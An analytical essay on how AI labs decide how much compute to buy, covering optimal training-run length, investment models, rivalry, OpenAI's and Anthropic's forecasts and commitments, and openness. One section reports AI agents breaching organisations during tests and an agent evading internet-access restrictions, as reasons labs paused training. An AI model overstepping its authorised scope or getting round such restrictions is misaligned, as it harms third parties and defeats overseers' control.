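A lab must also decide how long to train each model. Starting earlier gives the run more time before the planned release, but waiting lets the lab start with better chips and a larger budget. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) works out the best compromise.

Suppose the lab must finish by date T and starts at date S with hardware that it keeps throughout. The computing power it can afford grows at a continuous rate g, so the total compute of the run is proportional to

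e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting slightly longer raises the first factor at the rate g but shortens the remaining time. The total is greatest when g(T − S) = 1, so the best length is

T − S = 1/g

If affordable compute grows fivefold a year, g is ln 5, or 1.61, and the best training run lasts about 7.5 months. If algorithms also improve threefold a year and the lab can't change its method during the run, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the best length falls to about 4.4 months. These figures are slightly too low, because part of the fivefold growth in training compute came from longer runs. Dividing out that part, a factor of about 1.4 a year, raises them to 9.4 and 5.1 months.

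The result changes if the lab can add new chips during the run. It can then use a growing budget without waiting, so only better chips and algorithms give it a reason to delay. Using these two factors, Epoch AI later estimated a limit of 8.6 months on the length of a run, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2. Training runs have been getting longer and, at the current rate, would reach this limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, a lab would need to add chips faster to keep its training compute growing at the same rate.

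A lab doesn't lose much by missing the best length for a training run. Under the simple formula, a run twice as long as the optimum gets 26% less compute, and one half as long gets 18% less. A commercial reason to release a model early could easily outweigh that loss. Sevilla and colleagues also expected uncertainty to shorten runs, since a long run commits the lab to one method. A lab that rents a small share of the available chips has even more reason to start late, because it can rent many more for a short time just before its deadline.

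### The best investment for society

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how much the whole economy should invest in AI. Investment buys compute and research, which allow AI to do a growing share of tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for more investment. Epoch solves the model for an imaginary social planner who controls the entire economy and wants people to consume as much as possible over time.

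Epoch AI reported in a later discussion that, in some simulations, the best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion. That is about 66 times what the five largest US technology firms spent on all capital projects that year, which *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts at $380 billion. The simulated figure is so high mainly because the world's wage bill is about $50 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do all that work, it would be worth spending an enormous amount to reach that point sooner.

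This is similar to Patel's argument, but it gives a lab little guidance on how much compute to buy. The planner counts the benefits to everyone, whereas a lab receives only what its customers pay. GATE has no competing firms, and Epoch AI lists the lack of market structure and strategic behaviour as a significant limitation. The planner also can't go bankrupt if revenue arrives a year late, as a lab could.

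The standard version of GATE also assumes that the planner knows exactly how much compute each level of automation requires. An optional setting instead gives the planner several possible curves relating compute to automation, which are identical at first. All but one flatten before AI can do every task, and the planner can rule out a curve only after passing the point where it flattens. This uncertainty can reduce or delay investment. But the true curve always reaches full automation, so the model assumes something close to the strongest version of the scaling claim.

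### When rivals are buying too

Amodei questioned how much a lab would gain by buying $1 trillion of compute a year instead of $300 billion. Patel answered that the gain would be large if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded there would be some gain, but said the lab might go bankrupt before it benefited.

Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that if only one AI company existed, it would build slowly, wait for revenue and learn from each data centre before designing the next. By this reasoning, rivalry explains much of the industry's pace. GATE's planner has no rivals either and still invests trillions, so the conclusion also depends on how much the company thinks faster progress is worth.

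Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm's best choice leads to a worse result for all of them. He argues that overinvesting has only a financial cost, while falling behind threatens a firm's existence. To illustrate this with the earlier example, suppose that two labs face the same odds and pay only for compute to serve customers. Suppose also that if one buys for $1 trillion of demand and the other for $250 billion, the larger buyer takes $120 billion of expected profit from the smaller one. The table gives one lab's expected profit.

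| This lab buys for | Rival buys for $250bn | Rival buys for $1,000bn |
|---|---|---|
| $250bn | $119bn | −$1bn |
| $1,000bn | $139bn | $19bn |

Each lab expects to earn $20 billion more from the larger purchase, whatever its rival does. Both therefore spend $1 trillion and expect to earn $19 billion each, although they would have expected $119 billion each if both had bought less. This happens whenever the larger buyer can take more than $100 billion from the other.

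Goswami's claim that overinvesting has only a financial cost is more convincing for Amazon or Google than for an independent lab. If the labs in the example split the market evenly, the larger purchase loses $83 billion or more in four cases out of five. For a lab that can't absorb the loss, buying too much could be as fatal as falling behind.

The advantage from outspending a rival may also shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns will eventually leave even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' with little advantage in capability. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, for example, a lab with ten times its rival's compute would have a loss about 0.05 nats lower at Chinchilla's scale. If both then multiplied their compute by 1,000, the difference would shrink to about 0.016 nats.

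However, customers pay for what a model can do rather than for its loss, and they may pay much more for a slightly more reliable model. Models with almost the same loss can differ a lot in skill, as Chinchilla and Gopher did. Gundlach and colleagues also derive their main result for models that predict text drawn from a fixed distribution. If a better model speeds up a lab's research, a small lead could grow instead of shrinking.

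*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms competing in a market where the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, this competition leads firms to invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify. The paper compares this overinvestment with the canal and railway manias of the 19th century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s.

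If rivalry causes firms to overinvest, their spending is a poor guide to what they expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter use firms' investment to estimate how large a productivity boom would justify it. But a firm that is buying partly to keep up with a competitor may expect a smaller boom than its spending suggests. A lab that treated its rivals' orders as independent evidence of future demand could overestimate that demand for the same reason.

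Rivalry can matter even more when progress is dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats an investment as an option that a firm can use now or later. Waiting is normally valuable because the firm learns more before it commits, but a rival might take the prize in the meantime. If a catastrophe would harm every firm equally whoever caused it, a firm faces the same harm whether it or its rival moves first, so the harm doesn't affect its choice. Firms may then invest as fast as possible even when they expect the outcome to be bad for them. In the model, sharing enough of the winner's prize would remove this incentive.

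*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their compute to put into capability research. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that served their joint interest would lengthen this to 69 months. By the paper's formula, the labs would then put less than 0.1% of their compute into capability research, nearly halting it.

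These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also tests 25%. He then adjusts the strength of the contest until racing labs choose to use half their compute for research. This attributes to rivalry whatever the labs' other motives don't explain, so the result can't show how strongly rivalry affects real labs.

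The model does show why a lab might spend heavily on research despite diminishing returns. Cutting research from 50% of compute to 25% delays completion only from 18 months to 22.1, because compute keeps growing and returns to research diminish. A lab without rivals might accept that four-month delay to give its customers about 56% more compute, raising their share from 45% to 70%. In a close race, a rival could finish first during those months. In Gan's model, when only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls much less than under a rule that binds them all.

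## What labs bought on their forecasts and what followed

The newsvendor model takes the odds of each level of demand as given, but a real lab has to guess them. OpenAI and Anthropic have left the fullest records of their guesses. OpenAI published its early emails to defend itself in a lawsuit, and Anthropic wrote a prospectus to sell shares, so neither account is neutral. Still, the documents contain dated forecasts and sums of money that anyone can compare with later events.

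### OpenAI's 2017 forecast

In February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, Sutskever told its co-chair, Elon Musk, that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He wrote that large clusters of chips were worth having but talented people mattered more. By June 2017, OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and more computing power kept improving it. Sutskever now estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months. OpenAI (2024) released this correspondence during Musk's lawsuit, in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

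That July, Sutskever sent Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, a fuller plan. OpenAI would go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million in hardware and $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Its hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially, but he believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He thought scaling alone would not be enough, because several key ideas were still missing. He argued that past breakthroughs had come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. He expected researchers to find the missing ideas if they had hardware fast enough to run the right experiments in that time.

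Sutskever was right about exponential spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, roughly 900 times the budget he had proposed, and Brockman has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The power capacity of its data centres roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 puts capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts.

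Sutskever was much too optimistic about the cost and the dates. In 2025 alone, OpenAI spent more on compute, most of it rented, than the $10 billion he had allowed for hardware in total, and its spending is still rising. He also expected that by mid-2020 AI would have solved robotics completely, proved a long-standing theorem and begun to win programming contests consistently, none of which had happened by then. He was wrong partly because he thought deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for four or five years, which would have made $10 billion go much further.

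These errors probably didn't lead OpenAI to a worse decision, because donations can't support a lab that needs $10 billion, let alone one that needs $100 billion. In July 2017 Brockman outlined a plan for OpenAI to remain a non-profit until the end of that year, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at an unspecified date. Musk agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, but he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. The talks collapsed in September. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018 after the others declined.

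Brockman had meanwhile been talking to possible funders. He reported that people he could persuade that AGI might arrive within ten years had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn a limited return and the non-profit kept control. OpenAI had thus changed its ownership because of a forecast of compute needs, ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. The founders based the forecast on their Dota results, a few results from other labs and their own judgement.

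OpenAI chose which emails to release and blacked out parts of them. The emails are good evidence of what its leaders believed, but weaker evidence of how many colleagues disagreed.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

A lab can be right to buy compute and still use it on the wrong kind of scaling. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI made it with a bigger pre-training run, without the long reasoning of o1. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned users that it wouldn't beat reasoning models on benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

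GPT-5 followed in August, at $1.25 per million input tokens. Epoch found that it used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ord pointed out that labs initially spent so little on RL that they could expand it a great deal without adding much to their total spending. They can do this only while RL takes a small share of the budget.

GPT-4.5's loss may have fallen just as OpenAI predicted, and customers may have been unwilling to pay for the improvement, so we can't conclude from GPT-4.5 that the scaling laws had failed. Pre-training also didn't stop mattering for good, if Mowshowitz is right that it began to contribute again with GPT-5.3.

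The chips kept their value because the same hardware can run pre-training, RL or a chatbot, so OpenAI could change its methods without cancelling its orders. Sutskever's doubts about present methods are therefore a weaker argument against buying chips than against committing them all to one enormous training run.

### Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth

Anthropic planned for too little growth, the opposite of the mistake Amodei feared. It had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but Amodei said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, 2026). Annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in that quarter and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May.

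These are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. The $9 billion to $10 billion often given as Anthropic's 2025 revenue was its run rate at the end of the year. Its actual 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. The two figures can differ by a factor of two for a company growing this fast, so a forecaster who mixes them can easily overstate or understate growth by a year's worth.

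Anthropic met the surge by renting chips from a rival, xAI. In the spring it rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which had computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That was more than it had spent on compute in all of 2025.

Anthropic disclosed more detail in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. An amended filing in November added third-quarter figures. The table combines these disclosures. Readers can calculate the compute expense for the first and third quarters from Anthropic's six-month and nine-month totals.

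| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute expense | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | 131% | $3.4bn | $1.4 | −$1.7bn |
| Second | $11.6bn | 144% | $5.6bn | $2.1 | +$1.0bn |
| Third | $17.0bn | 47% | about $9.8bn | $1.7 | −$0.6bn |

Anthropic had arranged much of the capacity for these quarters 12 to 18 months earlier, and it pays for that capacity whether demand is high or low. When more customers came than it expected, revenue rose while the bill stayed nearly fixed. The rise to $2.08 therefore partly reflects how far Anthropic had underestimated demand. Better models and more efficient software also helped, but a lab would be wrong to attribute the whole rise to efficiency.

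The shortage became expensive in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its compute bill. Short-term capacity costs it "significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company gave this spending as a main reason for the loss, along with a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

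By buying too little compute, Anthropic lost some of its margin and an unknown number of customers who couldn't get the service they wanted. But its record sales helped pay the premium, whereas a lab that buys too much has to pay for compute without the sales to cover it. Anthropic's year supports Amodei's view that buying too much is the more dangerous mistake, although its premium would have been far higher if xAI hadn't had a data centre to spare.

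### Where the chips went

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic devoted at most 27% of its compute spending to serving paying customers and at least 66% to training, research and its own use of Claude. A year earlier, up to 44% had gone to serving customers. Amodei's hypothetical lab split its compute evenly.

Anthropic made this choice while it was turning demand away. It took in almost $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, so moving some chips from research to sales could presumably have earned it several dollars right away for each dollar moved. The larger share includes staff use of Claude, and some chips may suit only one kind of work. Even so, Anthropic evidently valued better models more than substantial immediate revenue.

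One reason may be that Anthropic's sales depend on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A lab that stopped improving its models might lose most of its sales within a year, roughly as Patel had argued to Amodei in February.

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

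After its surprise in early 2026, Anthropic quickly signed contracts. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Many of these are take-or-pay, meaning Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity.

News reports have given totals from $417 billion to $900.9 billion for Anthropic's commitments. Most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

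| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $417bn | Public filing, 26 October | Chips and servers that Anthropic must pay for in any case |
| At least $518bn | Earlier confidential draft | Spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| $782bn to $807bn | Sum of the deals named on 26 October | Also cancellable deals, upper limits and estimated future purchases |
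| $895.4bn | Amended filing, 2 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases, some of which run to 2045 |
| $900.9bn | Amended filing, 10 November | The same, brought up to date |

The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report of 29 September, described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Eighty per cent of that is $414 billion, almost the same as the lowest total.

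Adding up the individual contracts gives a similar figure. Anthropic generally can't leave its agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $431 billion on Tom's Hardware's list. Deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, bring the sum to $517 billion. The remaining $265 billion to $290 billion is spending Anthropic can more easily avoid or hasn't fixed. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accounts for up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can end that deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Google's TPU chips for 2028 to 2031 would add an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, and AMD's chips about $20 billion. The close match with the Reuters figure may be partly luck, since Anthropic kept revising its contracts between drafts.

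The full amount could exceed $900.9 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* points out that the November total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed sum. These probably include some of the purchases that Tom's Hardware counted, so adding the two totals would count those purchases twice.

The dates of the payments matter more than their sum. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Yeni Şafak calculated that the $417 billion equaled nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. It equals about five years of revenue at October's run rate of $81 billion, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate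 Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay next year's $70.7 billion. To that extent, it has kept to Amodei's rule of buying only what it could afford in a 10th-percentile year. Nobody outside the company can check whether it has also done so for 2029. By then it could have spent those savings, and it would need more than $100 billion in revenue, even in a bad year, to pay for compute.

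### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

The founders concede in the prospectus that the spending "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". They justify it by pointing to AI's exponential progress and promise to be "bold but sane", as the Hindustan Times reported. Their argument depends on demand as well as capability, and demand is much less certain than the bills the company has to pay.

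About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Herrera and Kahn (2026) explain in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that many of these businesses can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. By June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

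Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to 47% in the third quarter, an annual pace of 4.7-fold, down from about 35-fold in the second. Its models were still improving, so the slowdown mostly had other causes. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rose tenfold after early August. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers of Anthropic, pushed their staff to use in-house tools, and many firms limited their engineers' spending. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

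The slowdown departed less from the plan than it seemed to. Anthropic's run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach about $105 billion at the end of December, about twelve times the $9 billion of a year earlier. A forecast of tenfold growth could therefore turn out nearly right for 2026 as a whole, even though Anthropic had too few chips in the spring and paid extra for them in the summer. An accurate annual forecast doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will have the right amount of capacity in each quarter.

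Critics see a more basic weakness in Anthropic's ties to Google and Amazon, which are its shareholders, suppliers and resellers. Almost half of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026 went through the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If AI earned less than expected, the same companies would suffer in several ways at once. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" of falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that never arrives. The research firm New Constructs called the share sale "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility".

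Marcus sees no chance that Anthropic will meet its growth projections. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they are in many ways modest, and considers the company already profitable apart from accounting charges. Those charges explain most of its $104 billion net loss over nine months, and arose because the notes it had sold to investors, which convert into shares, rose in value. The loss is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic overspent on chips. Critics who cite it weaken their case, which the fixed payments after 2027 support much better.

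Investors sided with the optimists on Anthropic's first day of trading. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range it had set a week earlier, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting options and other securities that may become shares. The sale and a private placement raised $107.3 billion, most of it for Anthropic itself, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

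The share sale reflected an opinion about Anthropic's risk of ruin, and it also reduced that risk, because the money gives the company longer to grow enough to meet its contracts. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI is instead seeking $30 billion privately before a possible share sale in 2027, and that Altman called a listing in 2026 "ill-advised".

### Other ways to pay, or to need less

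Google and Meta make the same forecasts but lose less if they are wrong. If demand for chatbots falls short of the forecast, Google can rent its chips to cloud customers, and Meta can use its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. About half of Google's machine-learning compute already goes to its cloud business, and outside estimates in mid-2025 put the share of Meta's compute used for recommendations at about half. In the newsvendor model, a spare chip is worth more to these companies, so they can justify buying more chips.

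A company that owns many chips may not give them all to its AI lab. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch can't tell whether Google DeepMind had more to work with than OpenAI. Profits from other businesses can also pay for only so much. Capital spending now takes up most of the biggest cloud companies' operating profits, and both Google and Meta have sought outside money for data centres.

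The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the usual example of doing more with less. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model's final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, slower chips made to comply with US export rules. The run cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it shouldn't be compared with another lab's total budget. DeepSeek also didn't choose to limit its chip supply. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that export restrictions troubled the company more than a shortage of money did.

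DeepSeek shows that a follower can get fairly close to the leaders cheaply, partly by using methods that others have already tested, but it doesn't show that a leader could have spent as little. Even if a leader correctly forecasts what its models can do, followers can upset its revenue forecast by selling nearly the same thing for less. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch that freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still took almost two thirds of the spending.

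Some researchers have founded labs because they doubt that scaling present methods is enough. These labs include Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab and LeCun's AMI Labs. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that his company had raised $3 billion, and that its compute for research was closer to its rivals' than people thought because the rivals spend so much on serving customers. That is harder to believe given Anthropic's accounts, which show that it spent almost $6 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. Sutskever's company might still succeed if new ideas need less compute, but it doesn't have comparable resources for testing them. All three labs are too young for their results to settle whether scaling present methods is enough.

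### When fast progress became a reason to hold back

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After finding that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

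A longer interruption followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training at OpenAI had got round restrictions on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

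These pauses were responses to incidents, but a forecast led Amodei to propose that the industry improve its models' capabilities more slowly. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei proposed outside evaluators based inside the labs, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

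The same man used an expectation of rapid progress both to defend buying compute and to argue for slowing down. These positions are compatible, since someone who expects powerful AI soon may want the revenue from it and also fear what it will do. But they create tension inside a company, and Anthropic's critics think commercial goals are taking priority.

Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic won't slow down alone, that it played down the danger for investors, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. In its November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" see AI dramatically accelerate its progress, as defined in its own safety policy. Amodei recommends in his essay taking more time in exactly that situation. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Mark Zuckerberg,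 the head of Meta, implied that no industry-wide slowdown was necessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.

Anthropic argues in its defence that a lab that paused alone would fall behind its rivals. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument is reasonable up to a point. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors without similar constraints. But the argument is also convenient for a company with $900.9 billion of compute commitments, because nobody can test whether Anthropic would accept a binding limit until one exists.

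The contracts make a pause expensive, though perhaps less expensive than it seems. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers if it cut back on capability research. But in 2026 it could have used the freed chips to serve customers it was turning away, and its revenue might have risen for a few months. The losses would come later, as customers moved to newer models from rivals that hadn't paused. If every lab had to pause, Anthropic would avoid most of those later losses. Amodei's proposal would therefore cost Anthropic less if other labs joined, which is a good reason to propose it. It is also a reason for outsiders to ask what Anthropic would do if the other labs didn't join.

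### The labs that nobody asks about

OpenAI and Anthropic are poor guides to whether buying on a forecast pays off, because both survived to publish their numbers. A study of labs that filed for a stock-market listing in 2026 would leave out Inflection AI, which shared their outlook. In June 2023, Inflection raised $1.3 billion and announced plans for a cluster of 22,000 H100s, one of the largest in the world. Nine months later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.

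xAI is a less obvious case. It built Colossus 1 at great speed and then rented the whole of it to Anthropic. Its forecast of demand for chips was excellent, but much of that demand turned out to be for a competitor's models. It could let the building at a good price because compute was scarce. Had the whole industry overestimated demand, xAI would have been looking for a tenant at the same time as everyone else.

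Hindsight also distorts how people judge forecasts about labs that succeeded. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". OpenAI did change, raising billions from investors, so its later success doesn't prove him wrong. Sutskever's emails look prophetic if one remembers what he wrote about exponential spending and forgets what he wrote about robots.

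It would be the same mistake to conclude from one year of shortage at Anthropic that Amodei was too cautious in buying for tenfold growth. Customers wanted more than the company could supply, but a lab that buys only what it could pay for in a 10th-percentile year should expect demand to exceed its plans about nine times in ten. To judge his rule, one would need to know how many other outcomes were possible in early 2026, and how many of them would have ruined a company that had bought more.

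## Whether growing capability should make a lab less open

A lab that expects its models to keep improving also has to decide how much of its work to share. OpenAI's founders took a position on this within a month of announcing the organisation. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk about open-sourcing AI, which Musk and his colleagues had been praising in interviews. Hassabis wrote that it was no cure-all for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to an essay that made some of these points and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

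Musk forwarded the message and answered "Yup" to Sutskever's reply. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), a newsletter issue drawn from court records, reprints the exchange. Sutskever restated the essay's worry that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware build an unsafe AI, if AI improves explosively once it reaches some level and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one. Once AI was nearly within reach, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took OpenAI's name to mean only that AI would benefit everyone once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

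The words in brackets show that openness served OpenAI's own interests from the start. In the main text of its reply to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) ended its quotation of the email just before those words, but VentureBeat printed the full sentence.

OpenAI's founders privately planned to be less open than they publicly promised. In May 2015, Altman first proposed to Musk that they develop technology that "belongs to the world" through a non-profit, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. By November he planned a bylaw requiring researchers to get the board's consent before releasing anything that might endanger humanity, emails published by OpenAI show. A month later he told the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

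### The essay about a fast takeoff

Hassabis had linked to Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It begins with an alternative history in which well-meaning people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but that will destroy a hemisphere if it is assembled incorrectly. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

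Alexander then imagines a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who is faster because he skips the tests. Dr Good can win only if the best researchers join him and keep their discoveries from Dr Amoral. If Dr Good publishes them, Dr Amoral can download the design and switch it on while Dr Good is still testing.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence in about a month. Alexander thinks this is plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. He suspects that once AI has a few basic principles, it mostly needs more simulated neurons, which is an extreme version of the claim that scaling is sufficient.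 The second assumption is that control is hard, because nobody can learn from a cow-level AI how it will behave once it is smarter than its makers. Alexander accepts that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

Sutskever's policy doesn't suit a hard takeoff well. A lab that waited until it was close to AGI would have about a month to become secretive, and Dr Amoral might already have everything he needed from its earlier papers. If progress is slow, the lab has time to become secretive gradually, but there will be no intelligence explosion to justify the secrecy. The policy works best between these extremes, when progress is fast enough to be dangerous but gradual enough for a lab to tell how close it is to AGI. The record since 2016 looks closer to this middle case than to either extreme.

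Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would require computing on a large scale. If only a few organisations own that much hardware, a careless amateur can't use a published design. Sutskever's email made a similar concession by assuming that the unscrupulous builder had an overwhelming amount of hardware. But Hibbard's reply works only for published science. Someone who downloads a finished model's weights doesn't have to pay for the training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

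### What the policy assumes

Four claims support the policy: AI will become more capable, more capable AI is more dangerous, nobody can take back what a lab has released, and secrecy delays other people.

Capability has grown, but forecasts of AGI differ by decades, so a lab can't measure how close it is to AGI. It therefore needs another signal for when to become less open, and the obvious choice is to test for particular dangerous skills.

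Danger rises with capability in some fields. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes the jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as among the largest since testing began. In other fields the relationship is weak. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that people have used open image models to make vast numbers of fake sexual pictures of real people, and that many of these models can run on an iPhone. A lab that looked only at general capability would have missed this harm.

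The strongest claim is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and copies were circulating freely about a week later. A developer can ask websites to stop hosting a model, but it can't delete the copies people already have or see what they do with them. A lab that isn't sure can wait and still release the weights next year, though researchers and small firms go without the model in the meantime. Permanence also benefits honest users, because a hospital or scientist who builds on open weights doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw the model.

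Secrecy delays competitors, but not for long, because researchers change employers, rivals train on a model's outputs, and a successful product shows others what is possible. The measured lag between open and closed models gives some idea of how long the delay lasts.

### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated the effects of openness by how soon they occur. He thought nearly any kind of openness was good in the short term, because it let more people use existing code and ideas at little cost.

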